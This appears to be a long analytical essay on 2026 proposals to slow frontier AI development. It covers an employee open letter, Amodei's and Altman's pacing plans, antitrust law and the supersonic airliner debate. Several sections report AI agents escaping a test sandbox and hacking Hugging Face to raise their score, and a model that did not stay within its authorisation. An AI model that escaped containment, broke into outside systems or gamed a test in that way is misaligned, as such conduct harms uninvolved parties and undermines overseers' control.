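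Asking only for tools also made the letter easier to sign. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could support the letter even if they thought it was too early to slow down, and without accepting any particular view of the risks. The signatories' comments show how much they disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wants it slowed. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Dean Ball of OpenAI says in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

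The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

Antitrust law is another reason to involve the government. Two people told The Irish Times (*‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026) that AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. The law generally forbids rivals to restrict output together, however good their motives. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed but would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

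### Who signed and who endorsed it

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day. Of those signatories, 267 did not give their names publicly, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures a day later, the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August, and the total later reached 1,386.

Several signatories run research they might one day have to slow. They include Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, signed, as did Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, including Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and Shane Legg,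 who co-founded DeepMind. Amodei's name appeared only after the letter went online, perhaps because he did not want his employees to feel pressured to sign. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were not on the list at that point.

In figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of people who gave each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

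| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

These shares are rough, and the employee totals include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. But most employees did not sign, and nearly half of the signatures came from the company whose chief executive was most openly in favour.

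OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Meta declined to comment, Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was notably absent from the signatories' employers.

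Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it would be wrong to see the letter as a revolt by employees against their employers. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gives perhaps a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter and let non-profits lead it so that it would look more spontaneous and less like collusion.

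Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile article in a conservative Stanford student paper, traces their leaders and donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long funded work on AI safety. He treats these ties as evidence of a premeditated campaign. Readers are entitled to know about the ties, but nearly every petition has funders and organisers with a cause, and the ties do not explain why Meta's chief scientist signed.

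### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a closed environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on the test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Altman later said the company had paused training in response.

The letter appeared a week after that disclosure, and many news reports connected the two. Business Report's *AI’s race to the future faces a new question* reports that employees were already circulating the petition during that week, but it is unclear when the organisers began drafting it. The text does not mention the attack, and its argument resembles one Anthropic published in June, that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The idea clearly came before the attack, which probably did more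 to attract signatures than to shape the request.

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that on 24 July a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta urged the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google added their names later, while Anthropic did not. Open-weight models are about three to six months behind the best closed ones, so they could catch up if frontier developers paused for six months and the makers of open models did not. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. OpenAI can consistently oppose a ban and support pacing, but it would have to explain how pacing would apply to open models.

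The attack continued to influence the debate after the first headlines. In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a 91-page report on the agents' behaviour. According to Platformer, a technology newsletter, the report revived the argument over whether lawmakers should move quickly to create ways to control the pace of AI development.

### Hinton and Bengio in public life

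Hinton and Bengio can ask for more than company employees do because neither works for a frontier developer. Hinton has retired from Google and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-commissioned review of the evidence, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI. In October 2025 both called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

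In late 2026 Hinton warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He has also put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Both figures are an expert's judgement, and nobody can measure them. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton when he called for a pause on advanced AI, but Sanders had already introduced a bill for a pause in September. Hinton's authority would matter more if it persuaded an undecided legislator.

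Also in September 2026, Hinton and Bengio published a paper with Pachocki, Clark and others. The combination is useful because Pachocki and Clark know what their companies are building, while Hinton and Bengio usually learn about the newest systems later but have less to gain from the success of those systems.

### Staff who resign

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Employees told The Irish Times that he had said publicly what many of them were already saying in private. Some employees then urged senior executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, and a group named the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was organising across companies. Within days, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published his essay on pacing. Staff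 pressure may well have affected the timing, but both men had been talking about pacing before Coxon left.

Earlier resignations had less encouraging results. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future superintelligence, left in May 2024 and said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks and later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. His move took an expert from OpenAI and strengthened a competitor. It may have improved safety research at Anthropic, but it is hard to see how it slowed the race.

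### Two tests of employee power

Frontier AI companies depend on a fairly small number of people who know how to train the best models. If enough of them refused to do a particular kind of work, their employers would struggle to replace them quickly.

In 2018 Google employees discovered that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 of them signed a letter telling Google to leave the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The signatories made up less than 5 per cent of Google's workforce. Roughly the same share of employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* across the three companies in Trask's count.

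Giving in cost Google little money, however. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, while Google's parent company had taken in about $110 billion the year before. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Google employees' jobs later became less secure. In April 2024 the company fired dozens of people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons.

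The OpenAI revolt was much larger and concerned the company's main business. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

This is the best evidence that employees can overrule the people who formally control an AI company. OpenAI's employees had nearly everyone on their side, an immediate threat and somewhere else to work. But they used their power to restore a chief executive, against a board that existed partly to put safety ahead of profit. They also had a financial reason to do so, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Refusing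 to build more powerful models would go against their financial interest. OpenAI has also grown enormously since then, and if Olson is right about large groups, its workforce will be harder to organise.

A refusal would also have to cover several companies. Alexander thinks removing any single company would slow progress by less than 10 per cent, and its researchers would probably move to competitors, which might even speed progress up. Employees could instead promise to stop only if enough of their counterparts elsewhere did the same. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees have already tried to coordinate across companies, signing a joint letter when the US government was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on military use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their view of the government's approach: "That strategy only works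 if none of us know where the others stand."

### Inside knowledge and the risk of using it

Employees can also help to enforce restraint without refusing to work. They know about models that a company has trained but not released, and they would probably be the first to learn of a breach if companies agreed to a slower pace. A reliable way to report breaches would let them expose cheating sooner.

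Reporting concerns has been risky for employees. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI abandoned them and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

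In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked AI companies to support open criticism and stop using agreements that forbid it. The Hill reports that six of them stayed anonymous. The group also asked for protection from retaliation, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, and training a dangerous model may be legal. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also protects some employees of large developers when they report catastrophic dangers, but it mainly covers those whose job is to manage safety risks. An engineer who notices a problem in someone else's project may have less protection.

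Foreign employees have another reason to keep quiet. If they lose their jobs, workers on the main American visa for skilled staff usually have 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country.

### Shares and self-interest

Many employees own part of the company they might want to slow. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public, though Huo (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, that OpenAI would delay its sale. An employee whose savings are mostly in company stock has a strong reason to want any slowdown to come later or to hurt competitors more.

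These holdings can make a warning more believable, because the person giving it stands to lose money if others take it seriously. But signing *Pacing the Frontier* required very little sacrifice. It did not commit signatories to anything, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic were agreeing with their employer. A slowdown that kept the leading companies ahead could even protect their share prices.

### LeCun and the danger of central control

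Experts also disagree about how large the danger is. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, told the Washington State public affairs broadcaster TVW that the median AI researcher in surveys by AI Impacts sees about a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Even 5 per cent would be a very high risk to accept, but these are not firm estimates, because the answers changed so much with the wording.

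LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks the fear of an AI takeover is overblown. He expects AI to shape nearly all the information people receive, and told an interviewer, "I think capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger." A government that tracked AI chips closely enough to slow every frontier developer could abuse that power, or use it to protect a few large companies from smaller rivals and open models. LeCun now runs a company developing a different kind of AI, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his objection does not depend on it.

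LeCun is right that the word "governance" in the employees' letter leaves a lot open. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed it but hoped that the new instruments would not become sprawling or excessive. But leaving the race alone may also concentrate power, because only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models. LeCun's argument is therefore a better reason to limit what regulators can do, and to keep the leading companies from choosing them, than to have no means of slowing down.

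### Can the builders be believed?

Critics find it hard to take advice about slowing down from people whose jobs are to speed up AI development. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in late 2026 that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should stop it. Fithian wanted democratic governments to set the agenda and people to stop taking their cues from the industry. Most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* kept building AI, whereas Paul Berg and his colleagues had postponed their own experiments before asking others to wait.

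The signatories can answer that leaving would achieve little because someone less careful would replace them. This may often be true, but it is also convenient to believe and could excuse almost anyone in a race. A better answer is that people still in the race can give better evidence of a company's intentions than people who have left, and in the stag hunt each company needs to know what its rivals intend to do. Hinton cannot tell Anthropic whether OpenAI would hold back, but Pachocki can at least show that OpenAI's chief scientist wants the means to do so.

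That gives builders some credibility when they describe the danger and say what they would do if others joined them. They have much less when they propose the rules, because they would be subject to those rules and could profit from them. They could become more convincing by giving something up before the government acts. For example, Pachocki, Zhao and Sekhon could publicly refuse, whether or not their employers agreed, to hand AI research over to AI systems until outside inspectors had access to the work.

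## AI company heads who ask for limits

Unlike the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, their chief executives can postpone a model on their own. Since September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for limits on the whole industry, and both say they have slowed some of their own work. Both companies might profit from the limits they propose, so what they have given up is worth checking.

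### What Amodei asked for in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. He says this has made AI advance much faster since about the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

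Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because a delay is only useful if people learn from it. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

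Amodei's plan has three steps. Frontier developers would first give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants regulation but, because laws take time, also wants companies to set standards together in the meantime.

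### Five principles for a law

The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and describes what a law should contain. Amodei still rejects a complete stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

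Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises his five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What a law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it, and they disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable |
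| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get employee-like access to check a company's safety work |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if the regulator decides, before a much more capable model may help to improve its successor |
| Pacing | Regulators can block a model that reaches a set level of capability without safety and security to match |

These rules would apply well before a model goes on sale. A law about commercial products would not have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

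The waiting period would give human researchers time to study a new model before it starts to influence the next one. The company's staff and older models could keep working in the meantime, so a 75-day wait would slow development by less than 75 days. Someone would have to decide which models count as much more capable, and check that companies wait. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The speed limit therefore depends on the embedded evaluators, who could see what the computers are doing.

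### What Anthropic has postponed

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei says he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) from theft. He says that no security incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January.

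Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group had worked on making models more capable. The company also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Anthropic will also try its own waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Anthropic can still use it for safety and security research during that time if it judges the model safe to use internally. This wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one that Amodei wants the law to require. The difference makes sense if he fears that rivals will not wait, but it also suggests that Anthropic will risk little on its own.

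Much of Anthropic's work continued during the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that its current models stayed on sale, and Mynavi News reports that smaller research and development projects went on. That research partly offsets the delay. At the rates of algorithmic improvement Barnett cites, six weeks of progress would let the same chips do the work of roughly 14 to 60 per cent more chips, so a training run that starts in January could produce a better model than one that started in November. The gain may be smaller at Anthropic, which has moved people away from this research, and its competitors' algorithms are improving too.

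Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest competitor, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. But Mathur reports that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, so the same delay would use up at most a quarter of that gap. A short pause in America is therefore much riskier for the company that pauses than for the country.

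### Altman and Brockman's limits

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

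They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time, although competitors could learn from them.

Different companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability, 1 in 10^100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity is 10. If the other splits it into 125, its perplexity is about 6.3, though it predicts the passage no better. Companies could correct for this by counting characters instead. A harder problem is that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step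 reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted this. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable.

Diario TI also notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman want AI developers to set standards together, whereas Amodei wants them set by law.

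OpenAI can cite delays of its own. After the Hugging Face attack it paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and work on its next-generation Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a pause that Altman and Brockman say came "at a real competitive cost". The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorisation.

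A company whose agents have just broken into another firm has good legal and commercial reasons to stop and check its models, so these delays are weaker evidence of how OpenAI would behave without an accident. Shelving the release also may not have slowed OpenAI for long. HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線*, an article about the essay, links to a report with a headline about OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra.

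### Google, xAI and Meta

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed versions of Amodei's September plan within hours. Musk's version was much weaker. According to Outlook India, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would let the race continue out of public view, as the partial test ban did, and would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

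Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that AI companies already have a strong incentive to make their models behave, because customers will never buy a dangerous product. He said that refusing to sell faster cars until they are safe is different from giving up on building better ones. His argument about customers works for harms they suffer themselves, such as an assistant deleting their files, but it is less convincing when the victims are other people. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test in which Hugging Face had no part.

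Zuckerberg's alternative is for companies to use most of their computing power to serve users, leaving less for training. But a company that doubled its computing power and halved the share used for training would train as much as before. The rule would also be easier for Meta, whose apps have billions of users, to follow than for a smaller developer. And inspectors would need to distinguish models answering customers from models doing AI research inside the company, since both uses involve running a trained model.

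### A dropped promise and a stock market listing

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its new policy does not require a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's position since then has been conditional. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That is a reasonable position in a stag hunt, and it may help build trust. But the old promise was stronger, because it would have bound Anthropic even if everyone else had continued. Anthropic can also drop its new voluntary commitments, just as it dropped the old one.

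Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in mid-November. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* calls the listing the biggest initial offering in history. Before the listing, press estimates of the company's value ranged from about $1 trillion to more than $2 trillion. Its leaders now have many more shareholders who may object to a delay, although Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh a public purpose against profit.

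Investors did not seem to mind the delay. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up more than 10 per cent on the day Amodei announced it. The rise may have had little to do with his essay about caution, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and Reuters had reported that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about encryption. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day, which Mynavi News links to a passage in the essay about replacing outside software with programs that Claude helps to write.

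The listing could make Anthropic's statements more believable in one respect, because shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. If Anthropic had secretly started pretraining in November, it would have risked lawsuits as well as embarrassment.

Amodei has a more general defence of staying in the race, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A leading company adopts good practices, and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can set a good example from second place. If so, Anthropic could fall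 more than six weeks behind and still set one. Amodei answers that an example has more influence when the leader sets it, but he does not show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed.

### A fair test of sincerity

A company's restraint is good evidence of its intentions only if a company that cared solely about profit would have acted differently. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth 3 units of profit to any company. Outsiders can't infer a company's intentions from a delay that costs 2 units, because a company that cared solely about profit would choose it too. If the delay costs 5 units, only a company that values safety apart from profit will choose it.

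A fair test would therefore ask whether an act costs the company money, whether outsiders can check it, and whether it continues when rivals do not follow. The main acts so far do fairly well on cost and badly on checking:

| Act | Does it cost money? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it continue if rivals do not follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | It could have cost a great deal | Only partly | No, Anthropic dropped it |
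| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Probably, though research continues | Only with inside access | Yes so far, with a decision due in January |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A little | Only with inside access | Too early to tell, since it is a trial |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, by its own account | Only with inside access | OpenAI began alone, after failures of its own |
| OpenAI's perplexity figures | Perhaps, since rivals can learn from them | No, because they come from its own code | OpenAI did not wait for others to publish |

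The delay to pretraining is the best evidence for Anthropic, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November. It could settle this by letting its embedded evaluators publish the original schedule and confirm when training begins. January will be a better test than November. If Anthropic's security is still inadequate and OpenAI has just released a stronger model, another delay would be expensive and hard to explain as publicity.

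Amodei has been asking for a law since 2023, long before Anthropic was worth a trillion dollars, and in June 2026 he wanted mandatory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company risks little by asking for a law that has no chance of passing. But The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, so Amodei may now get what he asks for, which makes his requests riskier for Anthropic. Companies sometimes come to support rules on their own products, as DuPont did with ozone-destroying chemicals, but they can have commercial reasons for doing so.

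### Would the rules protect the leaders?

Critics call Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped by and for the firms they are meant to control. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the exemption request a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic.

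Rules can protect large companies without openly favouring them. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $500 million spends 10 per cent. Amodei replies, in a post that The Code reproduces, that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. A California law it backed exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and his preferred form of pacing would exempt any company still catching up. A challenger 90 days behind could then close most of the gap during a leader's 75-day wait.

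Amodei's proposals also count against the capture theory. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he says federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. A company that wanted regulation for its own benefit would probably instead ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect companies that follow the rules from lawsuits.

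The critics have a stronger case about the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, has a funder with personal ties to Anthropic's leadership. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Even an honest evaluator may hesitate to offend a client that pays so much. Bank supervisors, by contrast, work for public authorities. Congress could charge frontier developers a fee and let a public agency choose and pay the evaluators.

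### Why competitors fear agreeing to slow down

American antitrust law is one reason Amodei wants the government involved. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually decide whether an agreement is unreasonable by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead argues that a joint pause could easily look like an agreement to limit output. Anthropic and OpenAI can each delay a model independently without breaking the law, because the offence requires an agreement.

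Felstead examines a scheme in which evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, other companies hear about it and pause similar work, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but each may doubt that the rest will stop. A formal agreement would be more reliable but carry much more legal risk. A middle version, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, would be easier to defend. However, the notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

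A safety motive might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

Other lawyers think the fear is exaggerated. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver. They are right about shared research and warnings about security flaws,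 but Mondaq notes that the government's guidance on sharing cybersecurity information does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Competition authorities have also punished companies for agreeing to do too little. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies would face less legal risk if they agreed on a minimum standard that each could exceed.

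The effect of an exemption would depend on how broad it was. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which could help companies learn each other's intentions. That might be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need a penalty for racing, which a broader exemption could let them write into a legally enforceable contract. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

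A broad exemption is also easier to abuse. Companies that agreed to train fewer models could each save billions of dollars while charging customers the same prices. Felstead therefore wants any exemption to be narrow, with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion. He thinks a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at set thresholds would be simpler, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

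## The American supersonic airliner and genetically modified crops in Europe

Amodei and Altman hope to help write the limits that would bind their companies. Citizens have sometimes stopped a commercial technology against its makers' wishes, even while foreign rivals went ahead. In 1971, American campaigners persuaded Congress to stop funding a supersonic airliner. From the late 1990s, European campaigners and supermarkets kept most genetically modified crops out of the European Union's fields and shops.

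### A race to build a faster airliner

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which would carry passengers at twice the speed of sound. The Soviet Union soon began work on the Tupolev Tu-144. After Pan American took out options on six Concordes, President Kennedy committed the United States in June 1963 to a bigger and faster aircraft, the supersonic transport (SST).

*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), compares this decision to the nuclear arms race. Officials seemed to know that the aircraft was premature, but they saw no way out of the competition. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates in Kennedy's proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Kennedy said that technical failure, poor economics or too much disturbance from sonic booms might justify changing or ending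 the programme.

A sonic boom is the bang people hear when the shock wave from a supersonic aircraft reaches the ground. It can be heard along the whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. Kennedy's proposal limited the extra pressure while cruising to 1.5 pounds per square foot, but as early as 1966 an official told *The New York Times*, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." Boeing, which won the contract, had to abandon its movable wing because the machinery was too heavy. The design grew from 350,000 pounds to 750,000, and the expected boom grew to 2 pounds per square foot.

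### Eight booms a day over Oklahoma City

In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, now the Federal Aviation Administration) tested how much noise people would accept. From February to July, military jets made 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day. The FAA had picked a city friendly to aviation, where one job in four was in aircraft manufacturing and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. Even so, Slate (2014) reports 655 complaints in the first week.

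Borsky's *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* describes three rounds of interviews with almost 3,000 residents. Over the three rounds, the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 per cent, and the share who thought they could learn to live with eight booms a day fell from over 90 to 73 per cent. The booms also grew stronger, from an average of 1.13 pounds to 1.60, and Borsky thought this explained most of the extra annoyance.

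Sources differ on the number of complaints. News 9's *Mysterious 'Boom' Comes 50 Years After Infamous Oklahoma Sonic Boom Study* gives 12,389 calls and letters, while *The Supersonic Transport* gives more than 15,000 complaints. Borsky's report mentions 4,530 claims for damage. These totals understate the annoyance, because fewer than 5 per cent of residents called the FAA. Seventy per cent did not know where to complain, and only 4 per cent thought there was a very good chance that anyone would do something about the booms.

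According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, the FAA felt vindicated because 73 per cent of respondents found the noise acceptable. But if 100 million people had lived under the flight paths and answered as Oklahoma City residents did, 27 million would have found it unacceptable. The FAA's handling of damage claims also turned Mike Monroney, an Oklahoma senator and one of aviation's strongest supporters in Congress, against the SST. NASA's *Quieting the Boom* notes that another long test was planned over a different city but never took place.

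### Shurcliff, Garwin and Proxmire

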